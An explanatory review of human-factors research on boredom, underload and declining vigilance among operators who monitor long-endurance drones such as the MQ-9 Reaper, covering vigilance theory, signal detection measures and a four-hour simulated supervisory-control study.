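# Underload, boredom and declining vigilance in long-endurance drone monitoring

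## What a long drone watch asks of the operator

A long-endurance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that can stay in the air for a day or more while people on the ground direct it. Air forces call the larger types remotely piloted aircraft (RPA). The best known are the American MQ-1 Predator and the bigger MQ-9 Reaper. Their crews spend much of their time watching things such as a house, a road or a column of engine readings. The aircraft holds its course by itself, and an event that requires someone to act may happen once in a shift or not at all. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how well people can keep up such a watch, what wears their attention down, and which changes to the work would help.

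### Crew, aircraft and shift

According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, current as of January 2025, a Reaper has a crew of two: a pilot who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. They normally sit in a ground control station in the United States and fly the aircraft through a satellite link. A separate team near the airfield handles takeoff and landing, although the Air Force has begun to automate both.

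A Reaper drone can stay in the air longer than one crew's shift. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists an endurance of 27 hours, or 34 for the extended-range version. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an MIT master's thesis, put a drone pilot's average shift at 12 hours in the US Air Force and 8 in the Army. Those shift figures are old, but with 12-hour shifts a 27-hour flight would need at least three crews. Under the US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual for Reaper crews, the two crew members change over one at a time so that someone is always monitoring the aircraft, and each newcomer must get a briefing on the mission and the state of the aircraft.

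The Air Force allows one qualified pilot to operate the drone without a sensor operator above 2,000 feet, except during critical phases of flight (takeoff, landing, handovers between ground stations, use of the laser, an attack). The crew must check fuel, oil, electrical power, data link and engine at least once an hour, and they also follow the radio and the weather. Commanders may not give them other duties during the mission, and they may use only the electronic devices that the mission or flight safety requires. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes a press interview in which a Predator pilot described the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". He estimated that such stretches made up 90 percent of his time.

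Someone may come through the door at any moment. The sensor operator then has to notice the person, keep the camera on them and help to identify them, because the crew must positively identify a target before releasing a weapon. If the Reaper's single engine fails, the crew must abort the mission and the pilot has to glide the aircraft down.

During a lost link, a break in the connection between ground station and aircraft, the crew can do nothing about the problem. The aircraft flies an "emergency mission", a route that the pilot must prepare and keep up to date for weather, terrain, threats and closed airspace before the link fails. If the pilot's attention slipped two hours earlier and the route is out of date, nobody can correct it until the link returns.

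### Idle, strained and sleepy at once

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes occasionally. The computer continuously measures the results, compares them with the goals and makes corrections. The term describes a Reaper pilot's work in cruise well. It fits a sensor operator who steers a camera by hand less well, but that job becomes similar to the pilot's during hours of watching a house where nothing moves.

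Task load is the amount of work the system requires, whoever the operator is, while workload is the mental effort a particular operator needs to do that work. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) found no commonly accepted formal definition of workload. Researchers mostly describe it as a relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. By that description, the same quiet hour can require little effort from a rested operator and a good deal from a tired one.

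Utilization, the share of mission time that an operator spends handling events, is easier to measure. It excludes time spent only watching, so an operator who studies the screen for an hour without touching anything scores zero for that hour, as does one who sleeps through it. In one of the four-hour simulator studies, by Mkrtchyan and colleagues, the tasks required about five minutes of activity, a utilization of 2.1 percent.

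Underload occurs when a task demands too little to hold the operator's attention. Textbooks often illustrate the danger with the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an upside-down U on which performance is poor at both ends and best in the middle. Hart is rightly cautious about the curve. The original 1908 work related performance to arousal, and later writers replaced arousal with workload. In studies of people supervising several vehicles, performance clearly declined once utilization passed about 70 percent, but there was little comparable evidence for the low end when Hart wrote. Wang and Pinto do cite evidence that low workload can degrade performance. The curve cannot show how large that effect is or under what conditions it appears, so experiments have to establish both.

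Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged when the task does not allow it. Hart separates its cognitive side, in which the task seems unimportant or unchallenging, from its emotional side of frustration, dissatisfaction and low spirits. Vigilance is an aspect of performance, the readiness to detect rare, unpredictable events over a long period. A vigilance decrement occurs when people detect fewer events, or respond more slowly, as time on task grows. Boredom and poor vigilance often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

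Hart describes fatigue as a lack of mental alertness whose basic cause is too little sleep. Monotonous monitoring can also make someone who has slept well tired and less engaged. This is called passive fatigue, and it is easy to confuse with sleepiness because the two look much the same from outside.

One operator can experience all of these conditions at once. A sensor operator might be in the ninth hour of her shift at four in the morning, after five hours of sleep. Nothing has moved at the house since midnight. Her task load is low and her utilization is close to zero, so she is idle by those measures. Her workload may still be high, because it takes effort to keep watching a still picture for a change. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite research that found vigilance tasks demanding even though little happens in them. She is also bored and short of sleep. If the door opens and she misses it,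 nobody can tell from the miss alone which of these conditions was to blame.

The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may not help with another and could make it worse. More sleep would reduce sleepiness, but the operator would still have just as little to watch. A second task might relieve boredom, but it would add to the effort of someone already under strain and could draw her eyes from the door. A study that records only hits and misses over a long shift cannot separate these explanations unless it varies task load, time on task and sleep independently.

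### What automation leaves to the person

Automation produces the quiet hours, and it also makes the interruptions harder to handle. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable will automate everything possible, leaving the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must still check that the automatic system is working and step in when it is not.

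Stepping in requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge observed that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored for months may perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the system also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

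Operators who only monitor also lose their running picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who is monitoring and must act at once has no time to do this, and decides on minimal information. They take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

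Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm must monitor the source, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

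The automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, an autopilot that adds power to hold altitude can mask ice building up on a wing. When a computer decides faster and on more variables than a person can follow, the person monitoring it can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities it requires.

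Much of this carries over to the Reaper. The hourly systems check resembles the plant log and has the same weakness, since a crew can complete it without thinking about it. Automatic landing will take away practice in a skill that a crew may need if the automation fails. Engine failure shows the training problem most clearly. The U.S. Air Force forbids crews to shut down the engine in flight for practice. They may rehearse the glide with the engine at reduced power, but they must break off before touchdown. These precautions are sensible with an expensive aircraft, but they mean that a pilot can complete the manoeuvre only in a simulator or in a real emergency. Bainbridge preferred to let a plant's system shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft lacks that option because somebody or something has to keep it flying.

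Her argument applies less well to watching the camera feed. An alarm can sound when oil pressure falls because an engineer can set the abnormal value in advance. It is harder to specify which person at which door matters. In that part of the job, the operator does more than back up an automatic system and may be the only detector.

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and examples in industry, and reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory research, and a decline in average detections would not justify calling effective monitoring "impossible" beyond it. Her analysis of why the tasks left to the operator are hard does not depend on that figure. She concludes from it that the most reliable systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

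### How many aircraft one person supervises

In 2010 Hart described the aim of having one operator control several vehicles, instead of several people controlling one. The Reaper still has a basic crew of two, and even in quiet flight each aircraft needs its own pilot. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest drones need up to six people to control and maintain them, unless they are following a pre-programmed path.

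The ratio has begun to change in Ukraine, on a small scale. The same article describes a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in which one operator ran a scout drone and two bombers. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. Swarmer claims to have run tests with up to 25 drones. In 2026 the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics also claimed to have demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The highest figure comes from Chinese state television, which in March 2026 showed a system that supposedly lets one person control up to 96 drones through a command vehicle. Nobody has independently verified this, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. Demonstrations last minutes or hours under conditions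 that the maker chooses, so they reveal little about how one person would manage the same fleet through a night shift.

The United States is paying for software for the same purpose. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The announcement doesn't specify how many vehicles each person would control. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, describes the goal in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) as having a single operator control a mixed group of air, land or sea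 systems.

An operator who monitors more aircraft is not necessarily busier. If one aircraft needs help once in ten hours on average, ten aircraft will need it about once an hour, at irregular times and with long gaps between. The operator could still spend most of the shift waiting. When a call came, the operator might not have followed that aircraft's recent history, and so would have even less of the picture that Bainbridge's plant operators built up before their shift. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch of the prize that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which is a demanding standard for someone who has had nothing to do for fifty minutes.

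## Why people miss more rare events as a watch goes on

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more often they missed blips on the screen. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter written with tank crews in mind, these observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to do well. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why they were missing blips.

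Mackworth studied the observers' working conditions and copied their main features in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the apparatus as a thin line, like a clock hand, projected onto a plain white background. The hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer had to spot these double jumps during a two-hour watch in which nothing else happened. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then fell more slowly until the end. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on effective watching from Mackworth's work.

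Many later experiments produced the same curve. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) note in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* that the decline can begin within five minutes when the task is demanding. The smooth curve is an average, however, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that individual observers rarely follow it, so a squadron cannot use it to predict when a particular operator's attention will lapse.

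The laboratory watches were also busier than a drone crew's. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which a signal came about 30 times an hour. A sensor operator may wait a whole shift for one person to appear at a door. Observers detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer, so the laboratory figures could understate how much such an operator would miss.

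Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or information about how well the observer was doing could reduce or even eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Since a telephone call could restore performance, tired eyes are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer may miss a double jump because she can't tell it from an ordinary one, or because she suspects a double jump but isn't sure enough to report it. The hit rate, the share of real signals she reports, is the same in both cases. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that was not there.

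The theory treats each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. The evidence varies from one event to the next, and although it is higher on average when a signal is present, the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

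d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. With the mean of the no-signal curve at zero, a false-alarm rate of F places the threshold at −z(F), and a hit rate of H places it z(H) below the mean of the signal curve. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the means, which is d′. The criterion, c, is the distance from the halfway point between the means to the threshold. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the observer is cautious and wants strong evidence before reporting a signal.

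A hypothetical sensor operator is watching a door. Early in the shift, she reports 85 percent of the people who appear and raises false alarms for 5 percent of other movements, such as dogs and shadows. Her d′ is 1.036 + 1.645, or 2.68, and her c is 0.30. Two hours later, she reports 70 percent of the people and raises false alarms for 2 percent of other movements. Her d′ is now 2.58 and her c is 0.76. She can distinguish people from other movements almost as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she reports a person.

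The same drop in hits could come about in other ways, as these invented figures show:

| Operator's condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, with her mind elsewhere 18% of the time | 70% | 4.1% | 2.26 | 0.61 |

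In the third row, her threshold is unchanged, and her c rises only because the halfway point from which it is measured has shifted. In the last row, her eyesight and caution are unchanged. She performs exactly as she did at the start whenever she is attending, and reports nothing for the remaining 18 percent of the time. The formulas nevertheless show both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate also warn about this problem with periods without any response.

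A sharper camera would help an operator who can no longer tell people from shadows, but it would do little for one who sees a likely person and hesitates to report it. Clear instructions on how sure to be before reporting might help that operator more. Neither measure would help much while an operator is thinking about something else.

A stricter threshold may be reasonable. Suppose that 10 people and 1,000 other movements pass in front of the camera. At her early rates, the invented operator would catch 8.5 people on average and raise 50 false alarms. At her later rates, she would catch 7 and raise 20. Avoiding 30 false alarms could justify the extra misses if the crew has to investigate every alarm, but not if the mission was meant to find someone she missed. The crew cannot make this calculation on a real flight, because one appearance per shift is too few to estimate a hit rate and they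 cannot count the people they failed to see.

### What happens to sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed about the cause since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more cautious as a watch goes on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they become less sensitive. Raja Parasuraman later reconciled many of the results. In his analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Researchers call tasks that require this comparison successive, such as listening for a tone that is slightly louder than usual. In a simultaneous task, such as listening for a tone within a burst of noise, everything the listener needs is present at once. In Parasuraman's own listening experiment, hits and false alarms fell together in all conditions, which points to growing caution, but sensitivity fell only in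 the fast successive condition.

In 1995 See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that seemed to overturn this. They pooled results from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and calculated how far sensitivity fell between the first and last period of each watch. The average fall was 0.71, in units based on the random variation in the scores, and the great majority of conditions showed some fall. They concluded that observers do become worse at telling signals from non-signals in a wide range of tasks.

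The size of the effect varied widely with the task. The average was only 0.38 for slow successive tasks with simple sensory signals, such as a change in brightness. It was 0.91 for slow simultaneous tasks with sensory signals, but that average comes from only seven conditions. Drone monitoring is hard to classify, because an operator who has to remember how the yard looked a minute ago is doing something like a successive task, while one who looks for a human figure against a wall is doing something closer to a simultaneous task.

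Measured sensitivity can also fall when an observer has only become more cautious. Greater caution should reduce both hits and false alarms, but in most vigilance experiments people raise very few false alarms even at the start, so that rate has almost no room to fall. Only the hits drop, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. If an observer raises no false alarms at all, z(F) has no finite value and the analyst must substitute a small false-alarm rate. With a substitute of 0.5 percent in both periods, a fall in hits from 85 to 70 percent lowers d′ from 3.61 to 3.10.

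In a 2016 experiment, Thomson and colleagues showed that growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. People watched a stream of words and responded to those that named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers counted all the non-target words together, sensitivity appeared to decline. When they counted only the tempting words, the decline vanished but the growing caution remained. They concluded that sensitivity loss had little basis in fact as a general explanation for the increase in misses.

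Klein and Feltmate think that goes too far. They object that the argument leaves out much of the older research and concerns short, modern tasks. They accept that false alarms near zero can create an apparent loss, and they want researchers to classify the tasks again using methods that avoid this problem. The average of 0.71 is probably too high, but no one will know by how much until that is done.

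A newer method, which plots detections against signal strength, can also detect lapses, the moments when an observer does not respond however obvious the signal is. A cautious observer misses mostly faint signals, whereas one whose attention has lapsed misses obvious ones too. The first vigilance study to use the method found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies found only the last two to be dependable. More lapses would make someone watching a house more likely to miss even an obvious signal, such as a person walking out of a door in daylight.

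### Too much effort or too little

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes but not why. One explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this view in a 2008 paper, arguing that vigilance is hard, stressful work. If they are right, performance should fall faster when signals are harder to distinguish or events come more quickly. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did, and some evidence that sleep loss makes the decline worse.

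Underload theorists attribute the decline to boredom. In the older version of the theory, monotony leads people to respond without thinking, which researchers call mindlessness. In the newer version, their attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. If either version is right, the decline should be worst on the easiest tasks, and making a task more varied should help. There is also evidence for this view. People have done worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and they report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on.

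Grier et al. (2003) tested directly whether mindlessness causes the decline. They compared an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to make responding routine, in which people pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back when the critical signal came. If mindlessness were the cause, the decline should have been worse in the routine task. Performance declined in both, and people found the two tasks equally demanding and stressful. This counts against the idea that watchers start responding automatically. It is weaker evidence against the mind-wandering version, since repeatedly pulling one's thoughts back to a dull screen could also be tiring.

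Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's total attention shrinks when a task demands little. Their theory differs most from the depletion account in what it predicts after a quiet spell. If watching quietly saves resources, the operator should have plenty left when an emergency comes. If her capacity has shrunk, a sudden rise in demand could overwhelm her, even though she would have coped with the same rise during a busy hour. The clock test cannot distinguish between the two theories because its demands never rise. An engine failure after six uneventful hours would be a much better test.

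Thomson, Besner and Smilek offered a different explanation in 2015. They assume that the total amount of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default, so staying on task takes continuous control. As the watch goes on, people exert less control, and more of their attention goes to other thoughts. Off-task thinking should then increase as detections fall, and people should get worse at other tests of self-control during the same session. There is little support for this so far. One study found a small correlation between the decline in detections and a decline in control, while another found no decline in control.

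According to the opportunity-cost theory, people exert less control because they weigh, mostly without noticing, the value of the task against other uses of their attention. Rewards and feedback should then help, because they make the task worth more. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received regular feedback lost much less sensitivity than a control group (a standardized drop of 0.40 versus 1.09), and their shift towards caution was weaker. The depletion account has trouble explaining this, because it is hard to see how feedback could refill an empty store of resources. Its defenders could reply that feedback persuades people to draw on reserves they would otherwise hold back.

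Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to test three of these theories against each other. In two experiments, a total of 123 people did a detection task and a simulated driving task at the same time for about 12 minutes. A decline during fast stretches of the detection task would support overload, and a decline during slow stretches would support underload. If people were shifting their attention to wherever it was most useful, one task should improve as the other got worse. The results differed between measures and between fast and slow stretches, and Rann and Almor found some support for all three theories. The experiments are also a poor model of watching one house all night, because they were short and kept people busy.

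Hemmerich and colleagues describe one attempt to place overload and underload on a single scale, in which too little demand produces passive fatigue and too much produces active fatigue. In one experiment, detection declined sharply under both low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. Later studies did not always reproduce this result. Klein and Feltmate think that no single theory will explain the decline, and that several causes act together in proportions that depend on the situation. That seems right on the present evidence, but it gives a drone squadron no rule for predicting which cause will dominate on a given shift.

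### Does the display create the decline?

Peter Hancock, a human-factors psychologist, doubts that the decline reveals a weakness in people. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls it "iatrogenic", a medical word for an illness caused by treatment. Other people decide that the observer must watch and design a display that gives her almost nothing to see. In his view, she adapts sensibly when she pays less attention to it. He also thinks this explains why long watches are stressful, and that designers should take responsibility for the misses and remove the need for enforced watching.

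The Royal Air Force noticed the decline in radar observers on patrol before Mackworth built his clock, which suggests that it isn't confined to laboratories. Hancock could reply that the radar screen was itself an imposed and badly designed display, a description that also fits a drone's camera feed fairly well.

Hemmerich and colleagues answer him with studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which detection also fell over time. The driving studies may be less direct evidence. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared driving experiments with a list of 18 features of the classic vigilance task. On average, the driving tasks clearly had only 36 percent of these features, compared with 64 percent for other vigilance tasks, though the published descriptions often left out the details needed to judge. A driver who reacts more slowly after an hour may therefore be showing something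 different from the decline Mackworth found. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of people reading mammograms, in which the ability to detect the critical signs did not fall with time. Missing a sign on a mammogram could lead to a patient's death, whereas a miss in most laboratory tasks has no consequences.

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied professionals doing a familiar monitoring job. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, flew in a full-motion simulator. For part of the session, each served as the "pilot monitoring", who watches while a colleague flies and whose duties include calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. The experimenters counted these callouts, noted what else the pilot was doing, and asked roughly every two minutes whether the pilot's thoughts were on the flight.

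The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all of them. Their performance did not decline significantly from the first callout of a flight segment to the third. Interruptions explained some of the misses. Pilots made 42 percent of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82 percent when they were only monitoring.

The pilots' minds also wandered from the beginning of a segment, and they reported off-task thoughts at 36 percent of the prompts. On the approach to the airport, they had 84 percent of these thoughts in the gaps between altitude changes, with little apparent effect on their performance. The arrival phase, which came before the approach, had few such gaps. In that phase, pilots who reported an off-task thought soon after a callout was due had made the call 68 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent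 for those who were thinking about the flight. Those figures come from only 80 callouts, and the prompt came up to two minutes after the event, so the link between off-task thoughts and missed callouts is uncertain.

Some of this supports Hancock. The pilots, who had a varied job with real responsibilities, did not show the decline seen in the laboratory. But the segments lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, and with about 47 callouts at each position, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real fall of 10 percentage points. Altitude callouts are also regular duties that a pilot can anticipate, unlike a double jump or a stranger at a door. The experiment therefore cannot show that pilots would stay equally alert for hours. More troubling for drone work, the pilots missed 25 percent of callouts without any measurable decline, so a crew that changed over every quarter of an hour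 might still miss many events.

Casner and Schooler also compared the two pilots' roles when the automation was doing most of the flying. The same people reported off-task thoughts at 21 percent of prompts when they were responsible for flying the aircraft and at 41 percent when they were monitoring, although the two jobs would have looked much alike to an observer. A Reaper pilot in cruise is still responsible, at least formally, for flying an aircraft. Someone who oversees ten aircraft that fly themselves may feel much more like the monitoring pilot.

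## What operators did during four-hour, low-task-load drone missions

Hart had volunteers at MIT each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours, with access to a phone and the internet, while a video camera recorded how they passed the time. They had far less to do than the pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator, who had to call out an altitude every few minutes, and they worked for much longer. Mary Cummings, an aeronautics professor, oversaw the work, which Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues later published as a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013).

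### The mission

The simulated fleet consisted of a boat, two search aircraft and an armed helicopter, and a planning program divided the work among them. The operator could mark a place on the map for a search but could not choose which vehicle went there. When a vehicle came across a target, a window opened automatically. The operator panned the image until a symbol came into view, then labelled it hostile, unknown or friendly. The vehicles kept returning to hostile and unknown targets to track them. Once the helicopter reached a hostile target, another window opened and the operator had to approve the shot. A simulated command centre also sent chat messages, with a tone and a blinking border, and sometimes asked questions such as how many targets the operator had found.

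Hart took this software from an earlier experiment with ten-minute missions and modified it to make the task boring. The vehicles moved ten times more slowly, so one took almost an hour to cross the map. The software released only four targets, one at the start of each hour. The operators did not know this, so someone who had searched the whole map in the first hour could not tell that three targets were still to come. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the operator's group, a button blinked and the planning program proposed a new schedule, which the operator could accept or change.

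Hart tested 39 people, three at a time, in a mock control room. Each ran a separate mission, but they could talk to each other, eat, read, or browse the web on a second monitor. Software crashes spoiled nine people's data. The remaining 30 were 19 to 32 years old, and 43 percent had military experience. Everyone had practised on a ten-minute version of the mission, and newly recruited participants trained for about an hour and a half. Each participant earned $125, and the top scorer won a $250 gift card.

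### Work that nobody asked for

Hart expected the three groups to have utilizations of about 15, 10 and 5 percent. The tasks the system required took up much less time, averaging 1.87 percent of the mission, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. The group with the most frequent prompts had a required utilization of 2.41 percent, compared with 1.69 and 1.58 percent for the other two. Chu (2012), in *Study shows distractions may alleviate boredom and improve drone operators' performance*, gives the required share as 5 percent, which matches what Hart expected for the least busy group but not what was measured.

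The operators were busy for 11.4 percent of the time, or about 27 minutes, including some 23 minutes of work they had added themselves. Although the prompts changed how much work the system required, all three groups were busy for similar amounts of time, and the small differences between them were well within what chance would produce.

Most of the added work was ordering searches and revising schedules. On average, people made about 190 unprompted schedule revisions, or one every 76 seconds, whereas the prompts alone would have led to between 8 and 24 in the whole session. The least active person made 46 extra revisions. There were already signs of this in the ten-minute experiment. When the software prompted people every two minutes, those who otherwise kept to its rhythm revised the schedule more often than they were prompted to.

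Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with so little work and crave at least a moderate amount. That may be true, but the operators also had practical reasons to keep busy. They were competing for a prize and believed that targets might be hidden anywhere, so ordering more searches was an obvious way to find them. A new search began only after the operator accepted a schedule that included it, so ordering searches also led to schedule revisions. Operators who ordered more extra searches made more extra revisions, with a correlation of 0.91. The planning program was also imperfect, and Hart notes that it frustrated people. Some of the extra work was probably an attempt to correct it.

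A drone crew may have fewer such outlets. Hart's operators could send a vehicle somewhere new whenever they liked, but a crew ordered to watch one house has to keep the camera on it.

### Where the operators looked

Hart used the video to sort each person's time into three states. Directed attention meant facing the mission display and doing nothing else. Divided attention meant facing it while also eating, stretching, chatting or playing a game on the same screen. Distracted attention meant not watching it, for example while reading a book, answering email on the other monitor or turning round to talk.

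On average, the operators spent 34 percent of the time in directed attention, 22 percent in divided attention and 44 percent distracted. Divided attention was the least common state, although Hart had expected operators to cope with boredom mainly by doing two things at once in front of the display. Phones, homework, email and books took up the largest part of the distracted time. Individual operators were distracted for anywhere from 7 to 79 percent of the time. The difference between the directed and distracted averages is uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten.

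The three states describe only where people were facing. Casner and Schooler's monitoring pilots were often thinking about other things, and some of Hart's operators must also have daydreamed in front of the display, so 34 percent probably overestimates attention to the mission. The coding seems to have been consistent, since three raters agreed completely on the five recordings that Hart used as a check. However, a single camera covered all three people in the room, and a closer view might have shown more.

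Directed attention fell by about 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 7 in the third. Given the overall average, these drops imply that people gave the display their undivided attention for about 46 percent of the first hour, 34 percent of the second and 27 percent of the third. The figure for the fourth hour was about 29 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the third. Half an hour before the end, the timeline on the display went grey because no events remained. People could have realized from this that they were nearly finished and regained a little interest.

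Hart treats the fall in directed attention as a loss of vigilance. Participants did withdraw from the task, but people can look at a display less without responding to it any worse. Mastracchio and colleagues write in their abstract that reaction times "generally decreased across the 4 h, as did participants' ability to maintain directed attention". Taken literally, this means people responded faster as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned the routine. But the sentence pairs the change with a loss of attention, so it could also mean that reactions got worse. Hart's thesis gives reaction times only as averages over the whole session, so it can't be used to determine which reading is right.

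Average response times were fairly short. People took about 9 seconds to respond to the blinking schedule button, 19 to answer a chat question and 21 to set up a search requested by the command centre. (The thesis gives no unit, but seconds are the only plausible one.) Operators who were distracted for almost half the session could respond this quickly because the system alerted them. A tone or a blinking border accompanied each chat message, and the windows for identifying targets and approving shots opened by themselves. Hardly anything in the mission required operators to notice an event without help, such as a person stepping out of a door on a silent video feed.

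### What went with a good score

Hart scored three parts of the mission. The search score reflected how many targets the operator found and how quickly, on a scale from 0 to 4. The destruction score did the same for hostile targets on a scale from 0 to 2. On both, a lower score is better. The tracking score was the share of the available time during which the vehicles tracked the targets that the operator had found, so a higher score is better. Hart then fitted a linear regression to each, which estimates how far a score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same:

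search = 0.906 − 4.282u

tracking = 0.998 − 0.637u + 0.131d

destruction = 1.177 − 9.055u + 0.518g

In these equations, u is total utilization and d is the share of time in directed attention, both as fractions (0.10 for 10 percent), and g indicates whether the person regularly played video games. The equations explain 25, 19 and 33 percent of the variation in the scores respectively, so most of the differences between people remain unexplained.

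Utilization in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 18 percent. According to the equations, someone at the top of that range would score 0.56 lower on search than someone at the bottom, and 1.18 lower on destruction, which is more than half of the destruction scale. Lower scores mean faster results, so the people who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets sooner. The same difference in utilization would reduce tracking by about 8 percentage points.

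Hart explains the tracking result by saying that the software tracked targets best when people left it alone, and that every intervention delayed its assignments. People who watched closely had slightly better tracking, perhaps because they noticed when the vehicles were about to lose a target. A supervisor who watches a lot but rarely intervenes would suit this task, though people find that the hardest thing to do for hours.

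The evidence for this is thin. Both effects in the tracking equation barely reach the conventional threshold for significance, and the data fail the statistical tests for two of the method's assumptions. Tracking averaged 97 percent, which left little room to do better, and the equation predicts an impossible 101 percent for a person with 5 percent utilization and average attention. High utilization and poor tracking could also occur together without the first causing the second. Someone who found targets early gave the same few vehicles more to track, and someone who had lost a target might have worked harder to find it again.

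A similar problem affects Hart's finding that people with a higher required utilization reacted more slowly to chat questions and search requests. Hart connects this with Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when a task demands little. But utilization included the time people spent reading and answering chat messages, so a person who took longer over each answer would have a higher utilization for that reason alone.

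### The winner and the runner-up

The eight best performers divided their attention in quite different ways. Hart ranked them by adding the search score to twice the destruction score, on a scale from 0 to 8 where lower is better.

| Place | Distracted | Divided | Directed | Utilization | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 13% | 75% | 15% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 37% | 18% | 45% | 15% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 16% | 0.31 |
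| 4 | 43% | 26% | 31% | 7% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 35% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 12% | 0.51 |
| 7 | 69% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 36% | 23% | 41% | 17% | 0.59 |

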